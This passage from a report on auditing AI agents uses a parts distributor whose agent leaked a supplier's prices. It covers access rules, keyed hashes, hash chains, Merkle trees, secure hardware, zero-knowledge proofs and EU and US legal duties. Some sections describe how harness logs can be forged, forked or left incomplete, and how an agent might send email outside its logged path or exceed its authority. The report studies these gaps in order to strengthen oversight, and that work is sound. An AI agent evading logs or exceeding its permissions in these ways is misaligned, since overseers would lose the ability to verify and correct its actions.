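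| Managers of the buyers | Monthly totals | No access | No access |

None of these roles can edit an entry. The administrators can change storage settings and run scheduled deletions, and the log records both.

When supplier A complains, a compliance officer first uses the action records to identify the run, without seeing any prices. She then requests the content of that one run, giving the complaint as her reason. Once the head of internal audit approves, the system decrypts both drafts, and she finds the prices in the summary sentence. She never sees the content of the other 1,999 requests from that day. The engineers need to know how the price rule failed, but she can show them the sentence with invented figures in place of the real prices.

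Approval might take a day, which is too long if the agent is still sending out prices at two in the morning, so the distributor needs emergency access. The security analyst on call states her reason, a person from another department approves, and the system opens that day's content for four hours, then closes it automatically. On the next working day, somebody reviews what she read. The approver should not report to her, and the distributor needs enough approvers on call, or staff will find ways around the rule. The distributor should also count the emergencies. One a quarter is plausible, but three a week would suggest that the normal procedure is too slow.

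The distributor should also record who reads the log. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording each export of evidence as an event, which creates a second record of who inspected what and when. This record should include searches and views as well, because a reader can photograph a price without exporting anything. Few people should see it, because a buyer who saw that compliance had opened all her approvals would know she was under investigation.

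Access rights hide content from staff who have no reason to read it, but supplier A has to trust, without proof, that the distributor enforces them and that nobody holds both the encrypted text and the keys.

### Redaction and keyed hashes

Even an authorised reader rarely needs every name and number. Redaction software can replace them with labels, and well-chosen labels keep the information the auditor needs. If an email sent to supplier B shows "[price, supplier A]" in place of a figure, the auditor can see that supplier B received supplier A's price, but not what the price was.

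However, the software can label only what it detects. If it checks only columns for prices, as the distributor's release check did, every reader will see the figures in the summary sentence. It may also remove something that an investigation needs. The distributor should therefore redact a copy and keep the original under tighter access. Ojewale and colleagues similarly put hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs elsewhere.

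Removing names creates another problem, because the auditor can no longer tell whether two messages concerned the same customer. A hash seems to solve it. The same customer number always produces the same code, so the code can replace the number throughout the log. But a plain hash gives short numbers very little protection. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, from 00000000 to 99999999, and anyone who knows which hash function the company uses can try them all:

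1. Compute the hash of every possible number.
2. Save each number next to its hash.
3. Look up any hash from the log and read off the customer number.

At a million hashes a second, a modest rate for an ordinary computer, this takes 100 seconds. With 32-byte hashes, the finished list occupies about 4 gigabytes. The hash function has worked as designed, but there are so few possible customer numbers that someone can try them all. Prices are even easier to recover, since there are only 10,000 between €0.01 and €100.00.

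A keyed hash, such as the widely used HMAC, mixes a secret key into the calculation:

code = HMAC(key, customer number)

Without the key, an attacker cannot compute the code for any customer number, so trying all 100 million does not help. Guessing the key is also infeasible because a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The auditor can still follow one customer through the log because each customer's code stays the same. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in audit records and a restricted store for any full text. They note that keyed hashes cannot replace screenshots.

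Whoever holds the key can still reverse the codes by trying every number, so the people who read the log shouldn't have the key. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system for agents that splits the link between an agent and its owner across two public agencies. To identify the owner, authorities must compel each agency separately. The distributor could do the same on a small scale by leaving the log with the IT department and giving the key to its data protection officer.

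Patterns can still reveal who a customer is. If one code appears in a third of all orders, anyone who knows the business can guess whose it is. A new key each year would limit how long a reader can follow one customer, but auditors would then need the key holder's help to compare one year with the next.

### Hash chains

A hash chain can help show supplier A that the log is unchanged, which redaction and access control do not. The idea is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

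Each record's hash covers both the record and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". In the supplier case, the chain might begin like this:

1. The harness hashes the record of the blocked draft together with a fixed starting value, which gives h₁.
2. It hashes the record of the approval together with h₁, which gives h₂.
3. It hashes the record of the sent email together with h₂, which gives h₃.

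If somebody later deletes the block, the approval record will no longer match h₂, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break. But a person who controls the whole log can delete the block and recalculate every later hash, leaving a false chain with no breaks. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that such a rewrite of its log can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere.

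In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a hash-chained log of 10,000 synthetic records at ten positions. The chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the last record, because no later hash depended on that record. It never revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows each to a different person. Grouping the records into batches with a fixed hash for each batch exposed the edit to the last record, and publishing those hashes exposed the forks.

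The distributor should therefore regularly send its latest hash to an outsider, such as an audit firm, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The hash reveals almost nothing about the records. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 records on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 records, although this depends on the fees they assumed. At the 40,000 records a day estimated earlier, the distributor would pay less than a dollar a day. The researchers concede that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the companies can agree on one in advance. Records written since the last hash was sent could still be altered undetected, so sending hashes more often leaves fewer records unprotected.

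The company can still delete text on schedule if the chain covers only hashes of the content, as it does in *aiAuthZ*. *Mandato* (2026), which describes another control system for agents, also replaces sensitive arguments in its log with commitments, which are hashes that the company can later match to the original text. Somebody who knows everything in an email except one price could still guess it by trying prices until the hash matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that value with the text.

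### Merkle trees

To check one record in a chain, the auditor has to follow the chain from that record to a hash that an outsider holds, which may be thousands of records later. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For eight records, the distributor would build one as follows:

1. Hash each record, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
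3. Do the same again to get two hashes, and once more to get one, called the root.
4. Lodge the root with an outsider.

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the distributor gives the auditor record 3 and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn. If the final hash matches the lodged root, record 3 was in the log when the distributor lodged it and nobody has changed it since.

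Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The distributor would take about 26 days to write that many records. *Right to History* (2026) cites an older design in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

The distributor could therefore give supplier A's lawyer the record of the block and 640 bytes of proof, and keep the other million records to itself. The proof includes the hash of a neighbouring record, so each record should contain a random value. Otherwise the lawyer might guess what the neighbouring record says and check the guess against the hash.

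Encryption can be equally selective. In the system Bindschaedler and colleagues built, a master key generates a key for each batch of records, and the batch key generates one for each record. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. This protection depends on a cooperative audit. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the recipient can open every record in the batch.

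### Intact logs with missing events

These methods detect alterations to a record, but they cannot show that an event was recorded in the first place. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by making a harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

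Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for actions that pass through the system, so an email sent by another route would not enter the chain.

Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a coding agent, rejected replies that contained several tool calls and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, with no indication that anything was missing.

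Dai and colleagues found that comparing records with a separate ledger exposed alterations more reliably than reading the records carefully. To test careful reading, they altered copies of 115 records in one place each and asked three language models whether each record had been changed. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. The ledger was kept outside the harness and recorded what passed between the harness and the model. In a later set of runs, with the checking rules fixed in advance, comparing the records with the ledger revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

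The tests used coding agents, but the distributor's harness is also a single source for the record. In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record.

For outgoing email, the mail gateway can provide a second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments but the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway could settle this by recording which program sent each message. The distributor can compare the two logs by message identifier, recipient and hash without anyone reading an email. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the company's rule requires in the second record, so that it doesn't become another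 complete copy.

Zhao also shows that disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the distributor says that an employee approved every email its agent sent to suppliers in March. One email with no matching entry in a complete approval log disproves the claim. To support it, an auditor needs a matching approval for every email and evidence that no email is missing. The proof assumes that the gateway is accurate and that the team running the agent doesn't control it. At a small distributor, the same two people may run both.

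### Reading a random sample

The gateway can show that an email left, but not whether its wording revealed a price. Somebody has to read messages to find out, though not necessarily all of them.

Suppose a share p of all releases break the rule. A randomly chosen release complies with probability 1 − p, and n of them all comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor wants a probability c of finding at least one violation, she needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − c. Solving for n and rounding up gives the number of reviews:

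n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of bad releases | Reviews at 95% confidence | Working time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

In a month with 60,000 releases, a sample of 299 leaves more than 99% of the messages unread, which helps protect confidentiality. But if the auditor finds no bad releases in the sample, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the month's releases were bad, which could still mean nearly 600 messages.

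The formula also depends on several assumptions.

- **The list of releases is complete.** An email that never reached the log cannot be in the sample, so the auditor should draw from the gateway's list.
- **Every release has the same chance of selection.** She should choose individual messages and not whole days, because one faulty version of a rule may spoil every reply on a single day. She should also choose after the company has lodged its hashes, so that nobody can tidy up the selected records.
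- **The sample is small compared with the total.** If she checks a single day with 2,000 releases, of which 20 are bad, 277 reviews are enough.
- **The reviewer recognises every violation.** If he notices only 80% of them, she needs 373 reviews instead of 299.

Auditors could instead run automated rules over every record. Software could compare all 60,000 messages with supplier A's price list, and people would read only those that match.

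| | Random sample of 299 | Automated rules on every record |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | 299 messages, most of them harmless | Only the flagged messages |
| Kinds of violation it can find | Any that the reviewer recognises | Only those that a rule describes |
| If one release in 10,000 is bad | A 3% chance of finding one | Finds every one that matches a rule |
| Meaning of a clean result | The violation rate is probably below 1% | No message matched the rules |

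The two methods work best together. Rules find rare violations that somebody anticipated, and a sample of the messages that passed may reveal types of violation that nobody expected, such as prices in a summary sentence. Under Zhao's definition, though, a sample could never support the claim that an employee approved every email, so the approval rule has to run on all of them.

The auditor can also choose messages by risk. In the earlier example, the agent opened a price sheet and then wrote to another supplier 12 times a day. Reading all 360 of these messages from a month would take about 12 hours, only slightly longer than reading the random sample, and would be much more likely to uncover a leaked price. She would still need to review some messages at random, because the agent might have taken a price from its memory without opening the sheet first.

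### Sealed records held by a third party

Some records, such as the negotiating limits of two companies that share an agent, are too sensitive for even the company's own auditors to read routinely. The company can encrypt these records and deposit them with an audit firm or another third party.

The simplest arrangement splits the key between the distributor and the third party, so that neither can open a record alone. Their contract sets out who may ask to open a record, for what reason and who has to agree. Each run needs its own key, so that if supplier A complains about a run, the two parties can combine their parts and open only the records from that run.

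Until then, the third party can prove when it received the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot tell whether the record is genuine or shows a violation. A dishonest company could deposit meaningless text, so the contract should allow the third party to open a few records at random and compare them with another source, such as the mail gateway.

This costs little beyond storage and the third party's fee, and it works with any model. But supplier A must trust the third party not to lose its copy or conspire with the distributor. The distributor must accept that a court may order it and the third party to disclose more than the contract allows.

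### Attested secure hardware

Secure hardware allows software to read sealed records and report a result without revealing the records or the intermediate steps to the people who run the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. An outsider can check this statement against the manufacturer's keys.

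The distributor could use this to check a month of emails for supplier A:

1. The distributor and supplier A agree on a checking program and compute its hash.
2. The secure hardware loads the program and signs an attestation that contains this hash.
3. Supplier A verifies the signature and the hash.
4. The distributor's key service makes the same check and releases the decryption keys to the program.
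5. The program reads all the emails and returns only the number that disclosed supplier A's prices, with their record identifiers.

The program could include a language model that judges meaning, so it might find a paraphrased price that a simple rule would miss. Supplier A learns whether its prices leaked and doesn't have to read anyone else's emails. However, both companies have to trust the chip manufacturer, the hardware design and the program. Supplier A still needs the gateway's list to know whether the distributor supplied every email. The program's output also has to be narrow, because answering unlimited questions could gradually reveal the emails.

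Secure hardware is now fast enough to run large models, although the measured slowdown varies a good deal. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that it reduced throughput by 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100 chips, with smaller losses for larger inputs and batches. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured losses of about 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion.

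Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on the newer B200 chips. Secure mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% with four chips and 3% with eight. These results required careful tuning, and standard software settings could reduce it by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they compared the secure and ordinary modes on the same machine.

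*EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the overhead is high for small inputs and batches but falls as they grow. An audit should therefore suit this hardware well, because the distributor can check a month of emails overnight in large batches.

None of these measurements shows that the protection would withstand an attack. Asad and Grunseid measured its overhead and assumed the guarantee holds, while Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a security feature, switched off.

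### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true, and it doesn't require her to trust a chip. Kroll, Huey and colleagues applied this idea in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016, final version 2017) to automated decisions such as loan approvals and the selection of taxpayers for audits. Publishing the rules for such decisions can help people game them, but keeping the rules secret prevents outsiders from checking whether officials followed them.

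Kroll's talk about this work, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, describes a commit-and-prove protocol. For the distributor, it might work as follows:

1. Before the agent sends anything, the distributor publishes a commitment to its release rule.
2. For each email, it publishes a commitment to the text.
3. It then publishes a proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed email, gives the result "allow".
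4. Supplier A checks the proof without seeing the rule or the email.

The early commitment prevents the distributor from inventing a convenient rule after a complaint. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a similar scheme on a blockchain, in which nobody can back-date a record and the public can check that secret records comply with secret rules.

A valid proof can still mislead. In the supplier case, the distributor could prove that it had followed its rule exactly, even though the summary sentence contained supplier A's prices. Kim (2017) raised a related objection to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, arguing that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes and not in the code.

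Somebody therefore has to choose the right statement to prove. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post about their article, Kroll and colleagues suggest focusing on invariants, facts about a system that hold for any input. Supplier A might ask for proof that no email to supplier B contains a number from supplier A's price list. This would have exposed the leak, but it would miss rounded figures and flag numbers that matched by coincidence. As with secure hardware, supplier A would also need evidence that the distributor had committed to every email.

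Proving a simple comparison like this takes far less computation than proving that a particular language model produced a particular text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports average proving times of 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, 222 for Medium and 526 for Large, with only 16 tokens (short pieces of text) as input. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even Large has fewer than a billion parameters.

A specialised system called zkLLM handles a larger model, Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM took 388 seconds to create a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.36 seconds to check. If each of the distributor's 2,000 daily requests needed just one such proof, a single machine would take nine days to prove one day's work. Llama-2-7B is also far smaller than the model that Asad and Grunseid ran on secure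 hardware with a few percent of overhead.

Researchers are trying to reduce the time and data these proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which keeps the proofs for its parts below 4 kilobytes, but one part of each layer still becomes slower to prove as the model grows. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a model's internal values in about 6 milliseconds and checks a proof in about 12, but its proofs are 3.4 megabytes and reveal some of the model's weights and internal values.

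These proofs could help an auditor who suspects that a provider has quietly replaced the model she is testing. The provider would have to produce them, because the distributor doesn't have a hosted model's weights. The proofs would not show whether the model should have sent supplier A's prices, so the distributor has more use for proofs about its own release rule. It controls that rule, and the rule is small enough to prove.

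## What the law requires a company to be able to show

The distributor can choose whether to give supplier A a cryptographic proof, but regulators and courts can demand evidence it would rather keep private. No general law requires companies to log everything their agents do. Their duties come from separate rules on AI, personal data, health records, financial markets and company management. Most of these duties depend on what the agent handles or decides, and would also apply if an employee had done the work.

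Compliance staff also have to separate binding rules from guidance. EU regulations, US federal rules and court judgments bind the companies they cover. Draft standards, NIST's recommendations and regulators' general observations about agents are not binding, although a judge may consider them when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.

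The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The distributor would be a deployer if it bought its agent from a vendor, and both a provider and a deployer if it built the agent itself.

Article 12 sets minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the article states the log's purposes but doesn't specify its fields. It doesn't mention prompts, tool-call arguments or reasoning text.

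Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). aai-institute's *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers.

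The example retention schedule above keeps event records for 24 months and action records for 13, which would satisfy the minimum. It deletes content after 60 days, which would be too soon if a high-risk system's logs included that content. A company should therefore establish which records count as the system's logs before it sets deletion dates.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

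- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, listed in Annex I.

The wording of Article 12 did not change (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). But the Commission can limit duties such as logging for some regulated products if other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

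If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. A company could therefore run a high-risk agent without these logs well into 2028. Replacing the agent's model might count as a significant change, so the company should take legal advice before an upgrade. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

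### Why many office agents are not high-risk

Many agents that release business documents will never be high-risk under the Act. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education as examples of Annex III uses. Answering a supplier's question about a forecast is not one of them. The agent is also not a safety component of a regulated product, because under the Omnibus, software that only assists users or automates a service does not perform a safety function.

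The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to examine. The code doesn't make an agent high-risk.

The same software can become high-risk if the company uses it for something else. If the distributor asked its agent to rank job applicants, it would be using AI for recruitment. If it fed the approval log into an AI system that rated its buyers, it would be using AI to evaluate employees. The harness might be identical in all three cases, so compliance staff need a list of agents that includes what each one is used for.

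A system with an Annex III use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment before releasing the system and must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on how to classify systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

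### What the draft standards ask companies to log

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12 into something an engineer can build. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 connects this basis to the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it at that stage, but *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. The standard may therefore be close to publication or already published.

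VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes an earlier draft of the standard, which lists normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention as occasions for logging. The log should record timestamps, the components involved and, where privacy permits, the users. For errors, it should also record the failed operation, any retries, any escalation and how the system recovered. The distributor's blocked draft, second attempt and approval would fit this pattern if its engineers treated a block as an error. The standard sets no fixed format, so two companies could follow it and still keep logs that an auditor cannot easily compare.

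The European draft is further from completion. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entered its public comment stage on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first AI Act deadline. Following the standard would be voluntary, but if the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

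Under prEN 18229-1, a provider decides which events to log based on the hazards its system could create. Events may include changes in the system's inputs, performance, security status or data. An event can also be an expected change that does not happen. This helps auditors check approvals, because a harness could record that an approval was due and never arrived, instead of leaving a gap they have to interpret.

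If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs long enough to identify the harm and attribute it. Harm here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so a leaked price list would probably not count.

The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must be sufficient to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Action records with version numbers would provide much of this account, even without a record of the model's reasoning.

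### Accountability and breaches under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to an ordinary office agent whenever the agent handles personal data. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. Under Article 5(2), the controller must comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does, and it cannot meet this duty by saying that its agent is a black box.

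Article 5(2) does not require any particular log. The distributor might use written release rules, a list of access rights, test results and a sample of action records to demonstrate compliance. The minimisation rules described earlier also apply to this evidence, so the duty to demonstrate compliance does not justify keeping every word the agent reads.

Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised disclosure. Where appropriate, the company must also have a process for regularly testing whether its measures work. A release check that leaves no record is hard to test, because nobody can tell how many messages it stopped or how many it should have stopped.

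An accidental disclosure by an agent can be a personal data breach, even without an attack, if it results from a failure of security. Under Article 33, the controller must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It can skip the notice only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

The notice must describe:

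- the nature of the breach, with the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible;
- a contact who can provide more information;
- the likely consequences;
- what the company has done or plans to do about it.

If the company doesn't have all of this information in time, it can send it in stages. If the breach is likely to create a high risk for the people affected, Article 34 generally requires the company to inform them too. A vendor that processes data on the company's behalf must report a breach to the company without undue delay, so the vendor's logs matter as well.

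Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires the controller to document the facts of every personal data breach, its effects and the remedy, even when no notice is necessary. This is the GDPR's clearest rule against complete opacity about an agent's conduct, because a company cannot document facts it has no way to establish.

### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

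A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The information the firm later gave her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court had already ruled that the firm owed her a better explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided the firm had done enough. She challenged this decision, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose.

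An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used and how. Merely handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this standard. But the complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

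The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. For example, the firm could tell her that she would have received the contract if she had lived at the same address for two years longer. She could understand and challenge that without knowing the formula.

The firm had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court held that EU law precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

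A trade secret can therefore limit what a customer sees, but it doesn't allow the company to decide alone what to withhold. If the distributor's vendor refused to disclose its instructions even to a court, the distributor might be unable to defend a decision that depended on them. The distributor should settle this in the contract before the agent makes any such decisions.

### Health, brokerage and financial records in the United States

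A company's duties under US law depend heavily on its industry. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers health plans, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its rule on audit controls, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing or using electronic patient data. The rule doesn't specify which fields to log, but because it requires examining activity as well as recording it, a hospital that logged every file its agent opened and never looked at the log would meet only half of the requirement.

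Brokerage firms have much more specific duties for text. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep the business communications they send and receive, and any approvals, for at least three years. If a firm's AI agent sends a client an investment summary, the firm must keep the message itself, because an action record with a hash is not enough. It is less clear whether unsent drafts and prompts count as communications, so the rule may not cover the agent's entire content record.

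FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, has drawn attention to the risks of AI agents but has not written new rules for them. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents may exceed their authority, disclose sensitive data or reason in ways that are hard to trace and explain. The article also states that it creates no new legal requirements and that existing rules, which FINRA intends to be technology-neutral, continue to apply. A firm therefore has to supervise an agent's work under those rules, even though FINRA has not prescribed a log format for it.

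Companies that report to the SEC also need internal control over financial reporting, meaning processes that give reasonable assurance that their accounts are reliable. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess these controls every year. Management needs evidence to support its assessment, and at many larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls.

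This affects agents that can change the accounts. Suppose the distributor's agent could update purchase prices after reading a supplier's email. An auditor would want to see who approved each update, what changed and whether the agent could bypass the approval. A leaked price wouldn't make the accounts wrong, but if the agent used the same approval tool for emails and price updates, a flaw in that tool could affect both.

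### Oversight by directors and officers

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a court said in *Caremark* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. Later decisions allow shareholders to sue on the company's behalf if directors made no such effort or consciously ignored warnings from the system they had.

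In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated products killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk in its business. Managers had taken some safety measures, but those measures did not show that the board had tried to oversee food safety.

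*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers. The case involved the company's former head of human resources and allegations of sexual harassment. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to collect information in their area of responsibility and report serious warnings upwards.

Liability is hard to establish because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement. These cases do not require a board to read agent logs or a company to keep full transcripts. A board that receives quarterly figures on blocked, approved and wrongful releases would be in a far better position than one that never asked about agents.

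How much a board needs depends on the business. For the distributor, a leaked supplier price is embarrassing and perhaps expensive, but probably a less central risk than contaminated food was for Blue Bell. For a company whose main product is storing clients' confidential records, an agent that releases them could be as central a risk as contamination was for Blue Bell.

Under *Marchand*, a claim can be based on a company's lack of a reporting system for its central risks. Some executives may be tempted to keep few records so that no warning reaches them, but this is a poor strategy for those risks. The company has more freedom to decide how much to monitor smaller risks.

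### The duties compared

None of these rules uses the four steps of logging depth, so the last column below is a judgement about which records would normally be enough.

| Duty | Who owes it | What they must show | To whom | Sufficient logging depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Events relevant to risk, modifications and operation | Market surveillance authorities | Action records, with system versions |
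| GDPR, Articles 5(2) and 32 | Controllers; Article 32 also binds companies that process data for them | Compliance with the principles and suitable security | Data protection authorities | Action records, with written rules and test results |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers | What happened, whom it affected and the response | Data protection authorities | Action records and a copy of what the agent released |
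| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controllers that make significant, solely automated decisions about people | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person, or an authority or court if secrets are involved | Content records, with the decision criteria |
| HIPAA audit controls | Covered health organisations and their contractors | That they record and examine system activity | The US health department | Action records and evidence of reviews |
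| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokerage firms | Business communications and approvals | The SEC and FINRA | Content records for messages received and sent |
| Internal control over financial reporting | Companies that report to the SEC | That controls over the accounts work | Outside auditors and investors | Action records for changes and approvals |
| Delaware oversight duties | Directors and officers | A good-faith effort to monitor risks and respond to warnings | Shareholders, through the courts | No set depth; regular reports based on action records |

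Event records alone are not a safe choice for any duty in the table. Reasoning records do not appear in the last column. A company may find them useful, but it can normally meet these duties without them.

### The supplier case with business data only

Suppose the message to supplier B contained supplier A's prices and no information about any person. The GDPR would not apply to the prices, so the distributor would have no 72-hour deadline. Supplier A could not use Article 15 to demand an explanation, because only individuals have that right. The agent is not high-risk, so the AI Act would not require a log even after December 2027.

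HIPAA and the brokerage rules would not apply to a parts distributor. If the company reported to the SEC, its financial controls would cover the purchase prices in its accounts, but not the disclosure itself. Its directors would need a way to learn about serious risks, though one leaked price list would be very unlikely to make them liable.

The remaining duties would come mainly from the contract with supplier A and from trade secret law. The contract might require the distributor to report a disclosure or allow an audit. The EU's trade secrets directive protects information only if it is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Supplier A would want to show that it shared its prices only under a duty of confidence, and the distributor's access rights and release checks would help show that the duty was enforced.

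In this version of the case, the distributor could lawfully have kept very few records of what its agent did, since no general rule on AI required more. Keeping so few would have been unwise, because the distributor could not then have answered supplier A or found other leaks. Supplier A can change this by asking for action records and a right of audit when it negotiates the contract.

### The supplier case with personal data

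Suppose the purchasing sheet had a column of notes, and the summary sentence also told supplier B that supplier A's sales manager was on sick leave. This is information about an identifiable person's health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, and the employee's approval doesn't make the disclosure lawful.

Supplier A complains on Tuesday morning. At 3 p.m., a compliance officer reads the sent message and confirms what it disclosed. If the distributor becomes aware of the breach then, it has until 3 p.m. on Friday to notify the authority, unless it can show that the disclosure is unlikely to create a risk for the sales manager. It should not delay the investigation to postpone the deadline, because an authority may decide that the distributor should have known sooner.

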